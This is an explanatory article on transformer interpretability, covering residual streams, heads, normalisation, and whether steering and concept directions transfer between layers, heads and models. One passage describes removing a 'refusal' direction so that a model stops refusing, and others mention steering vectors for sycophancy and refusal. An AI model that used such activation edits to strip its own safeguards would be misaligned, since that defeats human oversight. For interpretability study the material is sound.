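# Whether a concept signal can be moved between layers and attention heads of a language model

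## Layers, heads and concept signals in a language model

A concept signal is the part of a language model's internal activity that varies with the presence of a concept in the text, such as the positive or negative tone of a film review. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, can measure this signal, copy it and add it back during a later run. A typical experiment does this at one chosen place in the network, so it doesn't test whether the copied signal would have the same effect in another layer or attention head. Answering that question takes some knowledge of what layers and heads are and how vectors pass between them.

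### One token's path

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of describing a transformer's computation for interpretability. The example here uses GPT2-XL, an old OpenAI model with 48 layers, and a prompt in the style of *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023): "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". It follows the computation at the last token, "is".

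The model starts with a fixed list of 1,600 numbers for "is", the token's embedding. This is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. If x is the vector that arrives, then

x' = x + attention(x)

x'' = x' + feed-forward(x')

and x'' is what the next layer receives.

The attention step brings in information from other positions through heads that work in parallel, 25 per layer in GPT2-XL. Each head multiplies the stream at "is" by one learned matrix to get a query, and the stream at every position so far by another to get keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and rescales the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head also multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix, which yields 64 numbers per position, and averages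 these vectors using the attention weights. An output matrix then turns the 64 averaged numbers back into 1,600, which the head adds to the stream at "is". If nearly all the weight falls on "horrible", the head adds mostly a transformed copy of the stream at "horrible".

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to expand it (typically to four times the width of the stream), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the original size. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at "is" into output scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. For this prompt, the relevant quantity is the difference between the logits of "terrible" and "great".

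Since every step is an addition, the stream after layer 20 equals the embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Elhage and colleagues note that added information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. This is the best initial reason to expect a vector from layer 10 to mean something at layer 20, because the additions carry it there unchanged. But adding a vector v after layer 10 also changes the outputs of the next ten layers, so the stream after layer 20 differs by v plus the changes in those outputs. If v is instead added directly after layer 20, the stream at that point differs only by v.

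### Normalisation and the length of activations

The two equations leave out one operation. In the models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, analyse, as in nearly all modern ones, each block works on a normalised copy of the stream:

x' = x + attention(norm(x))

x'' = x' + feed-forward(norm(x'))

The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, now common, skips the subtraction. In both versions, doubling x leaves norm(x) almost unchanged. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes from this that a block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

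Normalisation does not change the length of the stream itself, which tends to grow with depth. A toy calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length is about √L. On that model, the stream would grow by a factor of 1.41 between layers 10 and 20. Real growth can be faster. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of 1.55 over ten layers. Their favoured explanation, which they call a guess, is that normalisation makes an old feature hard to cancel exactly but easy to overshadow with slightly larger new ones. They also found that the length falls in some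 EleutherAI models and that the first token of a text behaves oddly. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers, the length grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B.

This has an awkward effect on experiments that move vectors. Suppose the stream has length 100 after layer 10 and 155 after layer 20. A vector of length 10 is a tenth of the stream at the first site and about 6% at the second, and after normalisation the next block receives a correspondingly weaker dose. A failure at layer 20 might then be a failure of dosage and nothing else. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by setting the strength relative to the local activation h:

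h_steered = h + α · ‖h‖ · v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is the vector rescaled to length 1. With α = 0.1 the addition is a tenth of the local length at any layer. The per-token form of the rule is sensible, because lengths at a single layer also vary, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports much more of that variation in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen.

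Adding a concept signal at the same strength to two layers does not make the layers equivalent. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the size of the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers.

### Places to measure

Researchers who study concept signals have to pick a site, meaning a layer, a component and a token position. Four kinds of component come up repeatedly.

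| Component | What it holds | Numbers per token in GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The embedding plus all additions so far | 1,600 |
| Block output | What one attention or feed-forward block adds | 1,600 |
| Head's internal vector | The weighted average, before the output matrix | 64 |
| Head's contribution | The same vector after the output matrix | 1,600 |

A head's internal vector and its contribution to the shared stream differ in their coordinates as well as their size. One could rotate the coordinates of the internal vector's 64 numbers and reverse the rotation in the head's output matrix without changing what the head computes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, make this point about any two matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. The internal vector therefore has no fixed meaning apart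 from its own head's output matrix, and copying it into a different head puts it through the wrong matrix. The contribution, taken after the output matrix, is in the shared stream's coordinates, so it at least makes sense to compare contributions from different heads.

Token position also matters. In GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues traced sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", a neutral word. Heads write a sort of summary there, which later heads use at the end of the prompt.

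The phrase "layer 10" can refer to different sites in a model, depending on the numbering convention. *Activation Oracles* (2025) counts layers from zero and uses "after layer N" to mean after both the attention and the feed-forward additions. Another convention calls the same site layer N + 1. A difference of one layer can affect results. The paper's models are trained to answer questions about activations inserted into them, and in the Llama-3.3-70B version, insertion after layer 0 gave results 1–11% worse than insertion after layer 1.

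### A concept direction

The simplest estimate of a concept signal is a difference in means, which is the average activation at one site over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. This vector is a concept direction for that site.

In a simplified example, the stream has three numbers instead of 1,600. Two positive reviews give (3, 5, 4) and (5, 5, 2), and two negative ones give (1, 5, −1) and (−1, 5, 1). The means are (4, 5, 3) and (0, 5, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction d = (4, 0, 3), with length 5. The middle number, which might reflect that all four texts are film reviews in English, cancels out.

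Tigges and colleagues did this with real activations at the adjectives of their template reviews, and computed a separate direction for each layer. They also tried four other methods. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the difference in means and the direction from a trained classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). The two least similar methods had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with all of them. This is good evidence that the methods were finding the same thing at that layer, but it isn't evidence about the next layer.

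### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a concept from activations. In the toy example, rescaling d to length 1 gives u = (0.8, 0, 0.6), and an activation's score is its dot product with u. The positive mean scores 5 and the negative mean 0, so the midpoint, 2.5, is a natural threshold. A new activation of (3, 5, 2) scores 3.6 and counts as positive. Researchers usually fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on other examples. High accuracy shows that the information is present in readable form, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses that information for its predictions.

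Steering changes a model's activations during a run by adding α · v at a chosen layer and position, where α sets the strength and sign. For example, adding d to the negative activation (1, 5, −1) gives (5, 5, 2), which is one of the positive activations. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, give an example in which a model is asked to comfort Alice, whose dog has died. With a sentiment vector added, the model calls the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". Steering can show that adding the vector at that site is enough to change the output in the expected way, but the model may use a different mechanism when it isn't steered. Adding a large vector in almost any direction can also disrupt a model, so a convincing experiment includes a random vector of equal length as a control.

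Ablation removes a signal to test how the model behaves without it. Researchers can replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, or remove only the part that lies along a direction. For (3, 5, 2), the last option subtracts 3.6 · u and leaves (0.12, 5, −0.16), which scores zero on the probe. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction while the model classified real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removal at commas alone accounted for 36 points of that. Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Zeros may push the network into states it never normally enters, which exaggerates the damage, while other components may compensate for the missing one, which hides it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work in which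 such compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less important than it was.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes three runs: one on a source prompt, one on a target prompt, and one on the target prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the source run. If the source is a positive review and the target is a negative one, any shift in the output from "terrible" towards "great" is the effect of the patch.

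Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of activation patching. Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs both of two components, restoring one alone does nothing, but corrupting one alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring one alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting one alone does nothing. A successful patch is also weak evidence of where the model computed the behaviour, because a patch at a late layer includes the results of every earlier layer.

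Ordinary patching moves everything that differs between the two prompts. To isolate sentiment, Tigges and colleagues also ran a version that swapped only the component along the sentiment direction. In pythia-1.4b, a small open model, the difference-in-means direction shifted the logit gap by 73.9% on template reviews and 27.5% on the Treebank, compared with 0.4% and 0.1% for a random direction. These are the best results across layers.

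### From layer 10 to layer 20

A concept signal's portability is the degree to which it keeps its effect at another site. To measure it, a researcher could compute a sentiment direction after layer 10, check that it steers the model well there, and add it after layer 20. The researcher would then compare the resulting change in the output's tone with the change produced by a direction computed at layer 20. This comparison does not necessarily show whether layers or heads are interchangeable, meaning that one could perform another's function.

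Even with the vector's length adjusted, the transfer could fail. Layer 20 may represent sentiment along a different direction, or the layers that would have acted on the signal may lie between 10 and 20, so adding the vector at layer 20 is too late to affect them. The transfer could also succeed trivially, if the unembedding directly converts the vector into a higher score for "great" whichever layer it is added to.

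The answer matters because it is easy to generalize a result from one site to the whole model, as in "the model represents sentiment as a single direction." The patching figures above come from each method's best layer, and Tigges and colleagues found that directions from template reviews transferred best to real reviews when they trained and tested them at a layer near the middle. These results are consistent with either one direction shared by all layers or a different direction in each layer.

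Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They removed that one direction from the output of every component, and the model stopped refusing. Because they removed it from every component at once, the result does not show that the direction means refusal everywhere, or that it had any effect at a particular component.

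Quirke (2026) similarly argues in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that showing an attention head matters in one prompt does not establish that its activation would carry the same computation into another.

This also matters in practice for monitoring or steering a model. If a signal can be moved between layers, one measurement can be used at many of them. Otherwise, each layer needs its own direction, and a layer-10 probe's failure to detect a concept at layer 20 is weak evidence that the concept is absent there.

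## Portability, interchangeability and a shared code as separate claims

If a sentiment direction from layer 10 still works when applied after layer 20, the signal is portable between the two layers, but the layers need not be interchangeable or share a code for sentiment. If we write a formula for each claim, we can build small models in which one claim is true and another is false.

### Raw, scaled and mapped portability

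Let E(t, w) be the average change in some output measure, such as the gap between the logits of "great" and "terrible", when a researcher adds the vector w at site t. Let v be the concept direction from site s. The portability of v from s to t is

P(s → t) = E(t, Tv) / E(s, v)

where T stands for whatever the researcher does to the vector on the way. A value of 1 means that the vector keeps its full effect, 0 means that it has none, and a negative value means that the effect reverses.

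| Version | Vector to add at t | What the researcher needs from t |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | v | Nothing |
| Scaled | λv, where λ is the average activation length at t divided by that at s | One number |
| Mapped | Av, where A is a fitted matrix | Activations from both sites on the same texts |

If the stream has length 100 at s and 155 at t, λ is 1.55. For the mapped version, the researcher fits a matrix A and an offset b so that A·h_s + b is as close as possible to h_t over many texts. A concept direction is a difference between two activations, so b cancels and A alone maps the direction.

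The ratio is mostly noise if v barely works at s, because the denominator is then close to zero. A low ratio might also mean that no vector of that size has much effect at t, which the researcher can check by adding t's own concept direction there. Mapped portability is the easiest of the three to achieve and the hardest to interpret, because A is so flexible. For the residual stream of GPT2-XL, A has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million.

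### Formulas for interchangeability and a shared code

Interchangeability is a property of components, and no concept appears in its formula. Let p(·|x) be the model's next-token probabilities for a text x, and p′(·|x) the probabilities after one layer or head has taken over another's job. The distance between the two models is

D = average over x of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p′(·|x) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, uses this distance for layers, and obtains p′ either by copying one layer's weights over another's (replacement) or by making two layers trade places (interchange). The components are interchangeable, on the texts tested, to the extent that D is small.

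A shared code makes demands on both writing and reading. Take a set of sites S, and let h_s be the activation at site s. The sites share a code for a concept if there is a single direction u such that

mean(h_s | concept) − mean(h_s | no concept) = a_s · u, with a_s > 0, for every s in S

and if every component that uses the concept at one of these sites does so through the same dot product, w · h_s. The numbers a_s allow the signal to be stronger at some sites than at others. If both conditions hold, v should keep its effect between sites in S, after scaling if necessary, as long as the same readers still lie ahead.

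*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a representation can be impossible to reuse: the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that no common decoder can interpret. Its experiments applied reversible coordinate changes to the outputs of image encoders. Using a different change for each sample cut the reuse score from 0.4096 to 0.0154, although no information was lost, and undoing the changes restored the score to 0.4096. Using the same change for all samples does not cause such a drop, because the decoder can adjust for it. By analogy, 48 separate probes might each read sentiment perfectly at their own layer of GPT2-XL while no single probe works at every layer.

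### A portable signal between layers that cannot trade places

In this toy model, the stream has three numbers, (c, n, y), where c is the concept signal, n records whether a positive word is present, and y determines the output. Layer 1 adds n to c, and layer 2 adds c to y. The input (0, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 1, 1) after layer 2.

Now start from (0, 0, 0), with no positive word, and add the concept signal (1, 0, 0) by hand.

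| Where the researcher adds (1, 0, 0) | Final stream | y |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Between the layers | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Raw portability is 1 from the site before layer 1 to the site after it. It is 0 from either site to the end of the network, because layer 2, the only layer that reads c, has already run by then. Scaling the vector doesn't change this, since (k, 0, 0) leaves y at 0 for any k.

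The layers themselves are not interchangeable. If they are swapped, layer 2 processes the input (0, 1, 0) while c is still 0, and layer 1 sets c to 1 only after layer 2 has run. The final stream is (1, 1, 0), so y is 0 instead of 1. Copying layer 1 over layer 2 gives (2, 1, 0), and copying layer 2 over layer 1 gives (0, 1, 0), so y is 0 in those cases too.

The "virtual weights" that Elhage and colleagues describe explain the difference. A virtual weight is the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, and it measures how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads. Layer 1 writes to c and layer 2 reads from c, so their virtual weight is 1. If the layers are reversed, it is 0, because layer 2 writes to y and layer 1 reads from n. The hand-made signal is already in c, so it only needs layer 2 to read it. Moving the signal across layer 1 therefore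 doesn't test what layer 1 does.

In this model, portability rises from 0 to 1 when the signal is mapped instead of copied unchanged. Suppose the researcher uses varied inputs to fit a matrix that predicts the stream after layer 2 from the stream before it. The matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1), which gives y = 1 even at the end of the network, but only because the matrix reproduces layer 2's computation. The example also shows that a fairly high similarity score doesn't guarantee portability. At the end of the network, the direction for the concept is (1, 0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 0, 0), yet the raw copy has no effect there.

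A portable signal need not indicate a shared code either. If layer 1 instead adds c − n to y and layer 2 adds n to y, the vector (1, 1, 0) gives y = 1 whether the researcher adds it before layer 1 or between the layers. But the final y comes entirely from the vector's c coordinate at the earlier site and entirely from its n coordinate at the later one. The vector works at both sites because it happens to have a 1 in both coordinates. The example is contrived, but a real concept direction has hundreds or thousands of coordinates in which this could happen.

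### Interchangeable heads that misread each other

The converse example uses a stream of two numbers, sentiment and formality. Two heads in the same layer have the same query and key matrices, and both put all their attention weight on a position where the stream is (1, 0). Head A's value and output matrices leave both numbers unchanged. Head B's value matrix rotates the vector by 90 degrees, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and its output matrix rotates it back.

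| Case | Internal vector | Contribution to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Head B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Head B with A's internal vector | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The heads compute the same function, so copying all of one's weights over the other's changes nothing and D is 0. But if a researcher copies A's internal vector into B, B's output matrix rotates a vector that was never rotated before, and a signal for positive sentiment comes out as a signal for informality. Raw and scaled portability, measured on sentiment, are both 0. Mapped portability is 1, because rotating the vector by 90 degrees before inserting it corrects the mismatch. If B had used a rotation of 180 degrees, the raw copy would have come out as (−1, 0), reversing the sentiment.

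This can happen in any transformer. Write a_j for a head's attention weight on position j, x_j for the (normalised) stream there, and W_V and W_O for the head's value and output matrices. The internal vector is r = Σ a_j W_V x_j, and the contribution is W_O r. Now choose any invertible matrix M, replace W_V with M W_V, and replace W_O with W_O M⁻¹. The attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so they stay the same, and M can move outside the sum:

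Σ a_j M W_V x_j = M r

W_O M⁻¹ · M r = W_O r

The internal vector has changed from r to M r, but the contribution is the same for every input. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output can identify only the product W_O W_V, not the two matrices separately. The training loss depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for every choice of M. M cancels in the product, so researchers can compare heads by W_O W_V as well as by their contributions.

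In GPT2-XL, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and each of the 1,200 heads can have its own M. Queries and keys have a similar freedom, since a change to one can compensate for a change to the other. Newer designs restrict some of this freedom. Many models now encode word order by rotating queries and keys (rotary position embedding), which limits the query–key freedom but not the value–output freedom (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so there is one M per shared value matrix, and every output matrix in the group must undo it (*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, 2026). Heads in the same group therefore share internal coordinates, but each has its own output matrix and may use the same vector differently.

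### The order of heads within a layer

A layer sums the contributions of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that moving each head's query, key, value and output matrices together only reorders the terms of the sum. With grouped-query attention, the reordering has to keep the heads of each group together.

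The definition of interchangeability can therefore mislead when applied to two heads in the same layer. If heads 3 and 17 are swapped, D is exactly 0, even if one tracks sentiment and the other copies names, because each head still performs the same computation under a different number. To test whether one head can replace the other, a researcher has to overwrite one with the other, which removes one of the two computations. Swapping layers is different because they run in sequence, so the swap changes the input each one receives.

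This list of freedoms may be complete for a single attention layer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves, under assumptions about the weight matrices, that the only changes that preserve the function of basic multi-head attention are reordering the heads and changing coordinates inside each one. For deep models with ordinary, non-linear attention, how far the function determines the weights is an open problem, according to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026).

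### One coordinate system for the whole stream

The residual stream has much less freedom, because the skip connection carries the old stream x past each block and adds it to the block's output, as in x′ = x + attention(x). The two vectors have to be in the same coordinates before they are added. Suppose x and the block's output are both (1, 0), so their sum is (2, 0). If the block wrote its output in coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, it would add (0, 1), and the sum would be (1, 1). That vector has length 1.41 instead of 2, so no later rotation can turn it into (2, 0).

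In *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing models, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) show that you can rotate the entire stream of a model with RMSNorm by a matrix Q if you also adjust the embedding, the input and output matrices of every block, and the unembedding. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the normalisation step. Using a rotation Q₁ before a block and a different rotation Q₂ after it requires an extra matrix, Q₁ᵀQ₂, in the skip connection to convert the old stream, and an ordinary transformer has no such matrix. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) uses an analogy with particle physics to reach the same result, that the whole stack shares one choice of rotation but every head allows independent choices inside it. He counts 11.1 million redundant parameters in GPT2-XL, 0.7% of the total. By his formula, about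 9.8 million of them are inside heads and only 1.3 million come from the shared rotation.

Sharing coordinates is a much weaker condition than sharing a code. Ashkboos and colleagues had hoped to use one rotation everywhere to concentrate the stream's variation in a few coordinates, so that they could delete the rest. They "quickly saw" that signals at different blocks were not aligned, and they had to compute a separate rotation for each block. So activations at different depths vary most along different directions, even though they share the same coordinates. This result is about overall variation, so a particular concept could still keep a constant direction across depths.

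### The symmetries that remain

Setting normalisation aside, Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it freely by rotating every matrix that interacts with it. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) includes normalisation, with the learned scale, or gain, that the model applies to each coordinate, and finds that far fewer symmetries remain.

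The gains in an RMSNorm model rule out most rotations. If two coordinates have gains of 2 and 1, swapping the coordinates swaps the gains. But rotating them by 45 degrees turns the gains into a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 (with one sign or the other) off it, and the model stores only one gain per coordinate, so it can't represent the off-diagonal numbers. If no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation step, the only changes allowed are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of each one independently. Sweeney checked five public models and found no two coordinates with the same gains at every step.

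LayerNorm is stricter because it also subtracts the mean. It turns (3, 1), whose mean is 2, into (1, −1) before rescaling. Flipping the second sign first gives (3, −1), whose mean is 1, and LayerNorm turns this into (2, −2). Flipping the sign back gives (2, 2), which points in a different direction from (1, −1). LayerNorm therefore allows only reorderings and a single flip of all the signs together. Full rotations are allowed again if the gains are multiplied into the neighbouring matrices, as Ashkboos and colleagues do, after also absorbing the mean subtraction where necessary. van Nierop's derivation gives no rule for transforming the gains, so his figure of 1.3 million should also be read as assuming that they have been multiplied in.

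Sweeney confirmed the theory numerically. Permitted relabellings changed the output logits by at most 0.00013 across seven architectures, whereas independent sign flips in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, produced an error of 105.8. In TinyLlama-1.1B, steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal kept their effects to within 0.00003 on average when he transformed them along with the model, but the indices of each vector's ten largest coordinates almost completely changed. A claim such as "coordinate 17 encodes sentiment" therefore applies only to one labelling of one model.

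The relabelling is the same at every layer, so it transforms the layer-10 and layer-20 directions together and leaves the angle between them unchanged. Arbitrary coordinates therefore don't explain why a raw copy fails between two residual-stream sites in the same model. When a raw copy fails between two heads' internal vectors, however, mismatched coordinates are the first thing to suspect, and the failure is little evidence about whether the heads do the same work.

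### Changes of site, prompt and model

A vector's effect depends on the model, the site and the prompt. Portability, as defined here, is about changing the site while the model and the set of prompts stay fixed. Researchers also use the word "transfer" for changing the model or the prompts, but those changes raise different problems.

When Quirke moves a head's activation into another prompt, he puts it back into the same head, so the internal coordinates match exactly. Any failure must come from the new context or from what the activation contained. An experiment that copies an activation to a different head in a different prompt changes both the head and the prompt, and either change could cause a failure. Two further runs are needed to separate these causes, one changing only the head and the other only the prompt.

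Moving a signal to a different model removes the common coordinates. Sweeney proves that the input–output behaviour of two models alone cannot determine the right map between them, since relabelling one model's coordinates changes the right map but not the behaviour. Shared ancestry helps a great deal. When he matched coordinates between base models and their further-trained descendants, 96.2% to 100% had stayed in place. A sentiment vector copied unchanged from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematical descendant had an effect of 1.18 on his measure, compared with 1.34 after a fitted rotation. In the opposite direction, the unchanged copy had the larger effect, 0.94 compared with 0.79. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B come from separate pretraining runs, and using one model's activations unchanged to predict the other's was worse than guessing the average (R² of −0.97). A fitted rotation raised R² to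 0.15, and a general linear map raised it to 0.47.

Even a good map between models doesn't show that a transferred signal will have an effect. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five small networks on handwritten digits and fitted a rotation between each pair. They could then identify which network a classifier came from in all 20 ordered pairs. They say this makes a network's signature detectable, but doesn't show that anyone could transplant the signature into another network or that it would keep influencing behaviour there.

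The same layer number may also not mark equivalent points in different models. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes models that exchange internal signals at an agreed point. In a four-block version, keeping the original layer number for that point gave an average recovery of 0.685 and a minimum of 0.190, even when the signal stayed within one model. Defining the point by its role, as the query position after the final block, worked reliably across the depths and widths tested.

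## How a concept's direction changes from layer to layer

Residual-stream sites in the same model share coordinates, so a researcher can compute a concept's direction after layer 10 and again after layer 20, then take the cosine between the two. Several studies from 2026 made this or a similar comparison, and most found that the direction changes a lot within a few layers. The implications for moving a signal are less clear, because the cosine depends on both how much of the old direction remains and how much the layers in between have added to it.

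### Risk-taking in four chat models

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions for risk-taking in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They mainly wanted to know whether a direction that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker also makes it take risks, and most of their directions changed only one of the two. They tried nine methods of building a direction. Some contrast instructions to take risks with instructions to avoid them, some contrast the model's own bold and cautious choices in a card or balloon game, and the rest contrast descriptions of personalities. Most methods compute a difference in means at the last token of the prompt, separately for each layer in a band around the middle of the network.

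The absolute cosine between a direction and its own version at another layer is about 0.5 when the layers are two apart and close to chance when they are eight apart, in all four models and every family of methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, chance is about √(2 / (π · 4,096)) = 0.012, the average absolute cosine of two random vectors of that length. So the direction for risk-taking becomes almost unrelated to what it was after eight of that model's 32 layers.

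The "risk persona" vector changes less from layer to layer than the others. To build it, the researchers have the model answer in a bold or a cautious persona and average its activations over the whole response. Versions of this vector taken 14 to 16 layers apart still have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5. The stability could come from the persona prompts or from averaging over many tokens, which may cancel effects specific to the last prompt token at each layer. Rebuilding one of the other vectors from response averages would help distinguish these explanations.

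There is also some indirect evidence against fast decay. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026), the vectors push a model to mention a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The researchers took each vector from the layer where a probe worked best in that setting, so vectors for different hints can come from different depths. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four still had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. A vector from an early layer, built on another dataset, had a similar effect on the output but did not align with the vectors from the other datasets. So two vectors with a low cosine may still have a similar effect, each at its own layer.

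### Rotation within zones of depth

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, made the broadest comparison, covering 17 concepts (including sentiment, deception, formality and negation) in 29 base models, for 493 combinations. For each concept, Henry took the difference in means at the final token across about 250 pairs of sentences. Henry also gave each layer a separation score by dividing the distance between the two means by the typical spread within each group. This score rises and falls with depth. Henry split the network into zones at the score's low points, with an average of 2.21 zones per combination, and compared the direction at each zone's first layer with the direction at its last.

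This entry-to-exit cosine averages 0.285. It is below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. GPT-2 has the lowest average of any model, at 0.103, and Qwen2.5-3B has the highest, at 0.489. Much of the change can happen between two neighbouring layers. The fastest-changing pair has a cosine of only 0.62 on average.

The figure of 0.285 depends partly on where Henry sets the boundaries between zones. Shorter zones give a direction fewer layers in which to change, and a zone's cosine has a correlation of −0.53 with the number of layers it spans. If every zone counts equally, instead of every combination of concept and model, the mean rises to 0.342. The largest single-layer change is safer to compare between models because it hardly depends on the length of the zone (a correlation of −0.07). Like Kocielnik and colleagues, Henry takes absolute values, so a direction that reverses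 completely counts as unchanged.

The changing directions aren't just artefacts of how Henry estimates them. Removing the concept direction just after the zones reduced the separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. Henry had proposed that a direction "settles" at the end of a zone and is best taken from there. Removing this settled direction worked better than removing the one at the zone's peak in 341 of the 493 combinations. But compared with control layers of the same number and similar depth, it worked better in only 263 (53.3%), which is no better than chance. Henry concludes that later layers are better in general and withdraws the claim that the settling point has its own advantage.

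A "settled" direction can still change later in the network. One layer after a zone ends, the cosine between the settled direction and the new layer's direction averages 0.828, excluding zones that end at the last layer, where the value is 1 by construction. Henry did not measure how much of the settled direction remains at the output.

### Baselines for noisy estimates

A random baseline shows how small the cosine is when two directions are unrelated. To judge whether a direction has changed, a researcher also needs the cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction at the same layer.

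*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a concept vector's estimated direction can vary when it is computed from few examples. The paper uses matched short stories to compute difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, in six models. With eight stories on each side, two independent estimates of the vector for the same concept and layer had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, although each separated new stories well. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories, and to above 0.99 with 500. A small experiment could therefore report a cosine of 0.4 between two layers even if the concept's direction were the same in both.

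Henry split the sentence pairs in half and found an average cosine of 0.970 between the two halves' directions in seven models, measured at the layer where the concept separates best. The direction at a zone's entry is probably noisier. If the true direction is the same at two layers and the errors are independent, the cosine between the two estimates should be roughly √(r₁ · r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the layers' split-half cosines. With 0.970 at the exit, the entry value would have to be about 0.08 to produce a cosine of 0.285. Noise at the entry may explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the entry estimate were almost entirely noise. This argument is weaker for Gemma-2-2b, whose split-half cosine was only 0.760 even at the peak, because each concept's variation is spread over many more axes than in other models.

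Cosines between raw activations need their own baseline. In UniAR, a model that handles text and images, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.75 between random activations in the middle layers, because they all share a large common component. In the toy reviews used earlier, the mean for positive reviews, (4, 5, 3), and the mean for negative ones, (0, 5, 0), have a cosine of 0.71, and all of it comes from the middle number, which has nothing to do with sentiment. Taking a difference in means removes this shared part, but comparing whole activations at two layers keeps it, so a cosine of 0.7 between them may mean very little.

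### How much of the old direction survives

Suppose the difference in means after layer 10 is u, with length 1. The next ten layers leave u alone but add a perpendicular vector of length q, so the difference after layer 20 has length √(1 + q²) and

cos = 1 / √(1 + q²)

| Length added, q | Cosine with the old direction | Length of the new difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
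| 1.73 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3.36 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 80 | 0.012 | 80 |

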